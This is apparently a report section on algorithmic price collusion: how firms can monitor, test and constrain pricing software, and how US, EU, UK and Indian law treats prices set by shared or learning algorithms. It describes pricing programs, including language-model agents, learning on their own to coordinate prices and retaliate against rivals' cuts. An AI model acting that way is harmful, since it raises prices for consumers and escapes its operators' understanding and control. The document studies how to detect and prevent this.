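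A random sample of 200 is enough to notice a common problem. If one price in ten were wrong, the reviewer would find about 20 a day. But retaliation can only follow a rival's price cut, which may be rare. Suppose 1% of the decisions, or 4,800 a day, come just after a rival's cut, and in 240 of those the program goes well below the rival's new price. The results depend heavily on how the reviewer chooses what to check:

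| How the reviewer picks 200 decisions | Sharp responses found per day |
|---|---|
| At random from all 480,000 | 0.1 on average |
| At random from the 4,800 that follow a rival's cut | 10 on average |
| From a list ranked by how far the program went below the rival | 200 |

Targeted sampling finds at least 100 times as many relevant cases as untargeted sampling for the same work, but it requires a log of rivals' prices and when the program received them. The reviewer still has to find out why each price fell, since the retailer might have been clearing old stock. If rivals never cut their prices, this method finds no cases to review.

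The ranking finds only the pattern it measures, so some random checks are still worthwhile. If the reviewer checks 50 random decisions a day for 30 days and finds nothing wrong, then by the 3/n rule given earlier, the problem probably affects at most 0.2% of decisions, which could still be 960 a day.

Reviewing price histories instead of single prices also helps. A price of 1.54 looks harmless on its own, but a chart of the week's prices could show that it followed a rival's cut and lasted only an hour. At 200 charts a day, one reviewer could cover the whole catalog in 100 days.

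### An inventory of models and data

An inventory lists every pricing program, the products it prices, its vendor and version, its data sources, whether it keeps learning in use, and who can switch it off. *Algorithms and Competition*, by France's Autorité de la concurrence and Germany's competition authority, calls an algorithm "descriptive" if a person can identify its strategy from the code or a description, and a "black box" if its behavior is hard to interpret. A firm can use an inventory to find forgotten programs and unexpected data feeds, but not to learn what strategy a black box follows.

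The inventory should also record which competitors use the same vendor, if the vendor will disclose it. Xu and colleagues conclude that lawful shared software and a conspiracy can look the same in the data, so they recommend asking how many independent decision-makers a market has. For a language-model agent, the firm should also record the underlying model, because in their experiments agents that shared a model showed more dependence on each other than agents that did not.

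### Limits on rivals' data

A firm can monitor whether its pricing algorithm uses rivals' confidential data more easily than it can monitor what the algorithm has learned. It can trace its data feeds, ask the vendor what data the model is trained on, and refuse any product that pools competitors' private information. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, agreed in November 2025 to use only rental data at least 12 months old. Such limits prevent firms from exchanging information through the vendor, but two programs can still learn to coordinate from public prices.

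It is less clear whether a firm should withhold public prices from its algorithm. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies sellers that change their prices at different times, and finds that collusive outcomes depend strongly on which information the algorithms use to set prices. That supports some limit on the algorithm's inputs. But the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether hiding rivals' prices prevents coordination, and a firm that ignores those prices altogether may misjudge demand and drift towards a monopoly price.

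One possible compromise is to delay the program's access to rivals' prices. In the earlier example, cutting its price from 1.78 to 1.60 earned the rival an extra 0.032 in one round, and a round of retaliation then cost it 0.073. If the firm's program did not receive the new price for three rounds, the rival would gain about 0.096 first, so the same retaliation would no longer deter it. Analysts could still use the full price history to estimate demand. However, the firm would also respond late to ordinary competition, and a program that keeps learning might compensate with longer or harsher retaliation.

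### Saved versions and decision logs

Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that the tools an authority can use to detect collusion depend on what it can see, which ranges from price histories alone to the complete code and training data. The same applies to a firm that investigates itself a year later. A firm that has only prices can look for suspicious patterns in them, while one that also saved a copy of the program and its inputs can test how that version would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

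Storage is rarely a good reason to delete these records. If each decision takes one kilobyte, the retailer's log grows by 0.48 gigabytes a day, or about 175 gigabytes a year. For a language-model agent, the log should include the full prompt, the reply, the model version and the settings that control randomness. Even then, the firm may be unable to repeat a decision if the provider has withdrawn that model.

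A firm can use logs and saved versions of its pricing programs to match a suspicious price to the program that set it, but someone has to look for such prices because the records don't flag them.

### Tests before each update

Before installing an update, a firm can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their prices. It could reuse the price cuts from a forced-deviation test as inputs. Trying nine lower rival prices for each of 20,000 products takes 360,000 queries across the two versions, or six minutes at 1,000 queries a second.

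A firm may need to put each query to a language-model agent ten times because the agent's replies vary. At one cent per reply, the full comparison would cost $36,000 for every update. Testing 200 products would cost $360 but could miss a change that affects only a few of the others.

A firm can compare an updated pricing program with the previous version to see whether it responds more harshly to price cuts. This comparison won't reveal harmful behavior that both versions share, so the firm also needs to inspect the responses themselves. It also can't show how a rival will react to the new version. If the program learns from every sale, there may be no separate update to test, and the firm would have to freeze and test a copy at regular intervals.

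### Price bounds

A price ceiling catches extreme prices, such as those caused by a faulty update, but not moderate coordination. In the benchmark market, a ceiling of 1.92 would permit every price up to the monopoly level. A lower ceiling would help only if the firm knew roughly what the competitive price was.

A price floor can weaken retaliation. If the program can't go below 1.70 and both sellers charge that price for one round, the rival loses only 0.019, less than the 0.032 it gained by cutting to 1.60. But this floor would also prevent the firm from charging the competitive price of 1.47, so the floor alone could keep prices high.

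Limiting the size of each change avoids that problem. If the program can lower its price by at most 0.08 an hour, its first response to a cut is no lower than 1.70. It can still reach the competitive price in four hours. It could also retaliate for several hours in a row, so the limit weakens punishment without ruling it out.

### Alerts on margins and reactions

Setting an alert for every product produces too many false alarms. If each alert goes off by chance in 5% of weeks, a retailer with 20,000 products gets about 1,000 false alarms a week. Averaging similar products removes much of the noise. If a typical product's margin varies by 10% from week to week and the variations are independent, the average across 500 products varies by only about 0.45%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because holidays and other shared causes affect many products' margins at once.

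The baseline matters as much. A margin that rises steadily by 40% over a year rises by about 0.65% a week, so an alert that compares each week with the last could easily miss it. Comparing current margins with those from before the firm adopted the software would reveal the rise, though costs and demand may also have changed since then.

A retailer can borrow part of the German petrol study's design to narrow down the cause. It could compare products that close competitors also sell with products that only it sells. A rise in the first group alone would be suspicious, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

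A firm can set alerts that count how often its pricing program undercuts a rival's new price or quickly follows an increase. These alerts catch visible retaliation and price-following, but miss responses that have not been triggered. Alerts on prices and margins also miss some kinds of coordination completely. A price-level test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the kind that Xu and colleagues constructed only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

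### Human approval

A person who approves prices can catch obvious mistakes, such as a missing digit. But an approver who sees one price at a time cannot see the policy behind it. Firms with many products also tend to need a threshold for review, such as a price change of more than 10%. A program that holds a coordinated price of 1.78 for months would never reach that threshold.

Staff may also come to approve recommendations out of habit. Morrison Foerster describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that Atlantic City hotels followed a shared platform's recommendations at a very high rate. A high acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them. A firm can find out which by inserting a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its staff reject.

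### Contract rights and a fallback rule

A contract can give the firm notice of updates, a list of data sources, its own logs, and a frozen copy of the program that it or an independent tester can query. If the program learns, being able to query it is probably more useful than being able to read its source code. A large retailer may be able to negotiate such terms, while a small marketplace seller usually has to accept what the vendor offers. Either can still attempt a regret audit, which doesn't require access to the code.

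The firm also needs a simple pricing rule, such as cost plus a fixed percentage, to switch to if it finds a problem. In the example, every hour of delay lets the program set another 20,000 prices. "Match the cheapest rival" would be a poor fallback because it takes away a rival's reason to cut its price, much as retaliation does. A cost-based rule avoids this, though the percentage must not come from the margins under suspicion. A fallback limits the damage from a problem but does not help the firm detect it.

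### What authorities ask firms to do

In September 2026, Glad told companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", and whether a tool pools competitors' non-public information or feeds it into pricing decisions. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad also urged them to involve antitrust compliance staff when they deploy pricing tools, to document the review as it happens, and to train the people who use the tools.

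The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) gives prosecutors questions to ask when they decide whether to charge a company and what sentence to recommend. It has no legal force, but it tells firms what prosecutors will want to know. Several questions concern pricing software:

- Do compliance staff understand the company's AI tools, and do they help assess the risks when it deploys them?
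- Can they get all the relevant data promptly?
- Does the compliance program monitor decisions made by AI for antitrust violations?
- How quickly can the company detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values?

The Department's definition of AI includes reinforcement learning and sets no minimum complexity, so even a Q-table would count. Software that only follows human-written rules falls outside the definition, although the Department separately mentions algorithmic revenue-management software. Prosecutors also ask whether a company has considered how its pay and rewards affect compliance, which is relevant if managers earn bonuses for higher margins.

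Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted in *Algorithms* (2021) that firms may not perfectly anticipate what a machine-learning system will do, but still held them responsible for overseeing it. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists six steps for businesses, three of which concern competitors' confidential information or the use of the same algorithm as a competitor. Another is to scrutinize data and algorithms where needed. For language models, this can include testing how differently worded prompts affect the output and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Experiments described earlier support testing the wording, but their results differ on how well such instructions work.

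The CMA also warns that agents setting prices autonomously could, in theory, learn to coordinate without being instructed to. According to the law firm Bristows, the CMA said in March 2026 that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The business should set boundaries, monitor the agent's outputs and intervene quickly. Bristows applies this to price coordination, but Pinsent Masons, another law firm, describes the CMA's guidance on agents as consumer law guidance.

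The Competition Commission of India comes closest to asking about the learned strategy itself. Its October 2025 study of AI and competition includes a self-audit guide for firms. Firms using the guide's checklist ask whether an algorithm could learn to align its prices with those of rival algorithms, whether it reacts immediately to a competitor's price change, and whether they have evaluated it for collusive outcomes. The checklist also covers most of the controls above, including decision logs, validation of updates, triggers for human review, and a way to suspend the algorithm quickly. Lokmat Times' *CCI issues guidance note advising enterprises to conduct self-audits on AI tools* reports that the Commission's chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, said the guide was meant for boards, managers and other decision-makers.

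The checklist does not explain how to answer its hardest questions. A firm can tick "evaluated for collusive outcomes" whether it has simulated one price cut or 3,150. Counting ticks would not help either, because "yes" is reassuring for some questions, such as whether a decision log exists, but a warning for others, such as whether the algorithm uses competitors' prices.

Much of the official advice concerns data flows, which a firm can check by reading contracts and tracing feeds. The advice is sensible because sharing confidential data through a common vendor is a well-documented risk. But a firm could follow all of it and still use a program that has learned, from public prices alone, to punish price cuts. Glad set a higher standard in a May speech, saying that a company cannot claim a serious compliance program if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. Glad did not say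 what would count as understanding a black-box learner.

### What firms are known to do

There is little published evidence on how firms oversee their pricing software. Surveys mostly measure how many firms use algorithms. The Norwegian Competition Authority (2021) found that 55% of responding companies used monitoring algorithms or other automated monitoring. Portugal's authority mentions a similar survey of monitoring and pricing algorithms in a note for the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). In the Indian study, 24% of the businesses surveyed used AI to forecast price trends. These figures don't show how many firms test a pricing program before installing it or investigate an unexpected rise in margins.

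In one British case, employees did monitor how their software reacted to a competitor, but they did so to maintain a price-fixing agreement. Two sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had set their repricing software accordingly. An article on the legal news site Mondaq quotes emails that staff exchanged when the software malfunctioned, including one that began "Presume your software is broken". The staff could recognize the malfunction because they already knew what the software was supposed to do.

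## Legal responsibility for prices no one can explain

The British poster sellers broke the law because they had agreed not to undercut each other, and their software only carried out the agreement. If two separate programs had learned to hold the same prices, buyers would have paid just as much, but a court might have found no agreement.

### Why courts look for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that all three require some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". EU law also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach an agreement. Firms may still adapt independently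 to what competitors do under EU law.

A firm therefore breaks neither law if it sees a rival raise its price and decides on its own to do the same. Hartline and colleagues quote Stephen Breyer, who wrote as an appeals judge in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but almost impossible to remedy. A court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

The economist Joseph Harrington argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that courts look for communication between firms because human managers keep their pricing strategies in their heads. Such communication gives outsiders some idea of why the managers set the prices they did.

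Harrington then describes two managers who each buy a learning program to raise profits. Neither understands the program or knows that the other has bought one. Prices eventually rise, and both managers are pleased and keep the software. Harrington argues that this is lawful under the Sherman Act because the managers acted independently, never communicated, and had no meeting of minds. Even a complete record of what they said and did would not reveal an agreement, because none existed.

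This is one scholar's reading of the law. The main US cases since then do not test it, because they concern competitors that used the same tool.

### Cartels, shared tools and separate learners

Ogilvie-Thompson, in *Slaying the Pricing Hydra*, a law journal article, uses a classification by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. It depends on what people did, not on how sophisticated the software is:

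| Arrangement | Where an agreement might lie | Position under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a cartel | Managers agreed on prices first | Illegal |
| Competitors share a pricing tool | They may have agreed to pool data or follow the tool's prices | Depends on the evidence |
| Separate programs learn to coordinate | Nowhere, if each firm chose its program alone | Probably lawful |

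In the best-known US case of a cartel run by software, David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in 2015. Civil cases have mostly concerned shared pricing tools. Enforcement has therefore dealt with the first two rows of the table, while most experiments on learned pricing concern the third.

The arrangements can produce identical prices, but investigators can usually find out who supplied a program and what data it received. It is much harder to find out what the program learned.

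### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two US appeals courts have considered claims by guests that hotels using Cendyn's pricing software formed a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. The software company is the hub, and its contracts with the hotels are the spokes. To prove that competing hotels fixed prices, the guests must also show a "rim", an agreement among the hotels themselves.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip argued on appeal that the hotels' separate licenses for Cendyn's pricing software had together raised prices. They had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected their argument in August 2025, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely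 by buying the same software, even if prices then rise. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, so the dismissal stands.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels made the allegation that was missing from the Las Vegas case. They say the hotels supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy data, knew their competitors did the same, and accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations. A district court dismissed the case in 2024, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026, and sent the case back. It decided only that the allegations were plausible, so the guests still have to prove them.

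Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) write in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the two rulings arguably conflict. Any conflict is limited, though, because the courts considered different claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive an early motion to dismiss if plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' confidential data.

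The Third Circuit also kept the case from ending early over the algorithm's opacity. The district court had wanted more detail on how the algorithm helped the hotels exchange information, but the Third Circuit said this amounted to asking guests to explain proprietary software before they had access to the evidence.

Another part of the court's reasoning is less convincing for software that learns. The guests allege that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The court reasoned that a casino-hotel with empty rooms should cut its rates, because extra guests also gamble. If none of the hotels cut rates, the court inferred, they must have been confident that competitors would not undercut them, and it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

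Experiments suggest other explanations for why sellers fail to undercut each other. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, programs kept prices high because they had never tried the most profitable alternative. In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers misjudged demand. A hotel's software could make either mistake without any agreement, so a failure to undercut is weaker evidence of conspiracy when software sets the prices. In its ruling, the court also relied on the alleged data exchange.

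### What the RealPage settlement controls

In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, and later added six landlords to the case. The government alleged that landlords shared confidential data through the software and agreed to use it to align their rents. On November 24, 2025, the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement, which RealPage had to follow while it awaited public comment and then court approval. The settlement contains no fine or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*.

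The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) separates training the models from running them to recommend a rent. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use competing landlords' confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation.
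- If the software limits how far rents can fall, it must limit increases equally, and each landlord must set those limits individually.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years.

The Department could design these terms without knowing how the models calculate rents, because they restrict the data and specific features of the software. The terms are a sensible remedy for pooled data, but none of those announced requires RealPage to test what its models have learned.

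Other claims continue. Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that the Department had reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. A federal court had also allowed a group of states to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords.

### When using a pricing tool could be a crime

The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges if competitors agree to fix prices. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) describes a November 2023 court filing in which the Department argued that competitors fix prices if they knowingly combine confidential data in an algorithm and rely on it, expecting the others to do the same. The Department argued that this applies even if the algorithm only recommends prices.

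In May 2026, Glad said that criminal charges are possible if prosecutors can prove such an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. Glad said the intent lies in "the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". Prosecutors have to prove that people acted intentionally, but not that they knew they were committing a crime. A lawyer's approval is no defense.

Suppose a manager sends confidential prices to a vendor, knowing that the vendor will use them to set competitors' prices and that the competitors are doing the same. In Glad's view, the manager cannot escape liability by saying that nobody understands the model. But Glad's theory still requires an agreement among competitors, so it does not cover a manager who independently buys a learning program, even though that manager also makes a human decision to rely on it.

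Glad said the speech did not preview a theory for bringing charges. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad also stressed in September that *Cornish-Adebiyi* is a civil case at an early stage. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* points out that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. Topkins pleaded guilty, and the Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case.

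### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under a firm's direction or control. A firm involved in illegal pricing therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set the price. Proving the infringement still requires showing an agreement or concerted practice.

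California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The definition includes public as well as confidential data, so it could cover a widely sold program that uses only public prices. It would not normally cover programs that two firms each build for themselves.

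AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but they need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law on rental pricing, which took effect in December 2025, applies to software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents on such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard. A landlord who never asks where the recommendations come from therefore takes a risk, but the law concerns the source of the data and not the strategy the software has learned.

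None of these three texts requires a firm to explain its pricing model or test it for coordination.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Existing law can discourage testing, because a firm that never tests its program keeps any profit from high prices and has no test report for plaintiffs to use against it. Suppose a firm in the benchmark market forces price changes on a copy of its program and finds that the program punishes price cuts. If the firm fixes the program and prices fall to the competitive level, its profit drops from 0.323 to 0.223 a round, or by 31%. If it keeps the program, plaintiffs in a later lawsuit could use the report to argue that the firm knew its high price depended on its competitor's restraint, although the report would not prove an agreement.

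Vendors of pricing software may also face liability. Hartline and colleagues cite Harrington's argument that a third party acts illegally if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level. A vendor that tests its software might learn that it produces such prices. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only if someone already strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A court therefore may not treat a vendor as having this knowledge if the vendor never wondered what its model had learned.

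The incentives to report are better when competitors share data. A company that reports a cartel first can avoid criminal conviction, and since January 2026 the Justice Department has also paid individuals for reporting antitrust crimes, starting with a $1 million reward. A data scientist who sees a vendor pooling competitors' confidential prices has a reason to come forward, and the vendor's customers have a reason to discover and report it first. Neither program helps when algorithms learn independently, because an employee who discovers this probably has no crime to report.

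### Prohibiting certain pricing algorithms

Harrington proposes that when software sets prices, the law should prohibit certain algorithms that support prices above the competitive level. An authority would prove a violation by examining the algorithm itself instead of looking for an agreement between firms. Harrington reasons that this is possible because an authority can get access to a program, unlike a manager's thoughts.

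Access to a learned strategy does not make it readable. Hartline and colleagues add that expert review of code is expensive and could expose trade secrets. But Harrington proposes a second kind of proof that does not require reading the strategy. The authority feeds data into the program and observes its prices, a method that resembles the forced price changes described earlier.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that such testing is enough, because a program can receive too many inputs to test them all. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. This is a bigger problem for a firm that wants to prove its innocence than for an authority that wants to prove a violation. If a program clearly punishes price cuts in 50 realistic situations, the authority does not need to know what it does in billions of others.

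It is harder to decide which responses to prohibit. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 in the benchmark market and one cuts its price to 1.60. The table shows three ways the other seller might respond in the next round:

| Response to a price of 1.60 | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1.53 | The most profitable price for that round, so ordinary competition |
| 1.60 | Matches the cut |
| 1.78 | Ignores the cut |

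A ban on undercutting a competitor that has just cut its price would prohibit ordinary competition but still permit matching, which can be enough to deter the cut. The seller that cuts its price earns an extra 0.032, but one round with both sellers at 1.60 then costs it 0.051. If the law banned matching as well, the other seller would have to ignore the cut or respond only weakly, which is a new form of Breyer's objection.

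A narrower rule could prohibit prices clearly below the most profitable price for that round. Calvano and colleagues' programs would often violate it, since they responded even to small price cuts with prices well below that level. But the authority would need good estimates of costs and demand to apply the rule, and the rule would still miss price matching and high prices that involve no threats. Harrington acknowledges that whether the proposal is practical is an open question and sets out a research program to investigate it.

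If the ban applied regardless of knowledge, a firm would be liable even if it did not know what its program had learned, so it would have a good reason to test the program before using it. The firm could not use the program's opacity as a defense as long as the authority could run the program. But if the firm had overwritten the version under suspicion, the authority would have nothing to test, so the ban would also have to require firms to keep old versions.

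### Making a data audit the standard

Hartline and colleagues suggest that the law could require pricing algorithms to keep passing their regret audit. The audit does not involve the model itself, so it works even if no one can explain the model. It also would not matter whether the firm knew about a problem, and the firm would have a strong incentive to check its own regret before the auditor did.

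But Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can pass the audit with prices above the competitive level if it ignores information that would lead it to charge less. They accept this because a regulator cannot see what sellers know. A firm might therefore leave useful market data out of its pricing program, whether or not it intended to coordinate.

The amount of data needed is the more immediate obstacle. Almost no firm could collect enough to guarantee accuracy, so an authority could not reasonably treat every failure as a violation. It could instead use high estimated regret as a reason to investigate, since an investigation requires less certainty than a penalty.

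### Strict liability for high prices

Under strict liability, a firm would have to pay for charging prices above the competitive level, whatever it knew or intended. This would remove the incentive to avoid testing its pricing algorithm, because evidence that the firm knew about the problem could not increase its liability.

In the benchmark market, for example, each seller earns 0.100 more per round when both charge 1.78 than it would under competition. Its customers pay about 0.31 more than the competitive price on 0.414 units, an overcharge of 0.127. If the seller always had to repay the overcharge, it would do better at the competitive price. The high price would still be more profitable if the chance of having to repay were below 79%. With triple damages, which private plaintiffs can win in US antitrust cases, that threshold falls to 26%.

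Such a rule could influence even a program that nobody understands, provided the firm subtracts expected damages from the profit it reports to the program, as in Garra's simulations.

This approach requires the court to know the competitive price, and an error about a seller's costs could lead it to penalize ordinary competition. A firm can also be liable for a price that it cannot profitably avoid. If its competitor stays at 1.78, the firm earns the most by charging 1.61, which is well above the competitive price of 1.47. It would owe damages even though it had no incentive to charge less. Comparing its price with 1.61 instead would be fairer, but that is essentially the regret audit.

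If firms are legally responsible for prices they cannot explain, some might abandon useful software or charge less than the competitive price to be safe. Large firms could buy insurance or hire economists to defend their prices. A petrol station owner with rented software and one local competitor would find both much harder.

### Shifting the burden of proof

A less drastic option is to shift the burden of proof to firms once an authority has found suspicious prices. For example, if margins rose only where all competitors had adopted learning software, each firm would have to show that its program was not coordinating. A firm that could not explain its program would lose, so firms would have a strong reason to keep records and run tests before anyone asked.

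How fair it is to make firms respond when a screen flags their market depends on how many of those firms are innocent. Suppose firms coordinate in 100 of 1,000 markets, and a screen flags 80% of those markets but also 5% of the competitive ones. It flags 80 coordinated markets and 45 competitive ones, so in 36% of the flagged markets the firms have done nothing wrong.

Those firms might be unable to prove it, because tests on a firm's own program do not show how its competitors' programs would respond.

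Requiring a firm to produce evidence would be more reasonable than requiring it to prove its innocence. The firm would have to hand over its logs, cost data and a working copy of the program, and a court could draw an unfavorable conclusion if the firm had destroyed them. The authority could then run the competitors' programs together. A firm that did not know what its program had learned would face no penalty for that alone, but it could not use its ignorance to block the investigation. Where a vendor holds the program, the duty would have to apply to the vendor too, since a small seller cannot hand over software it only rents.
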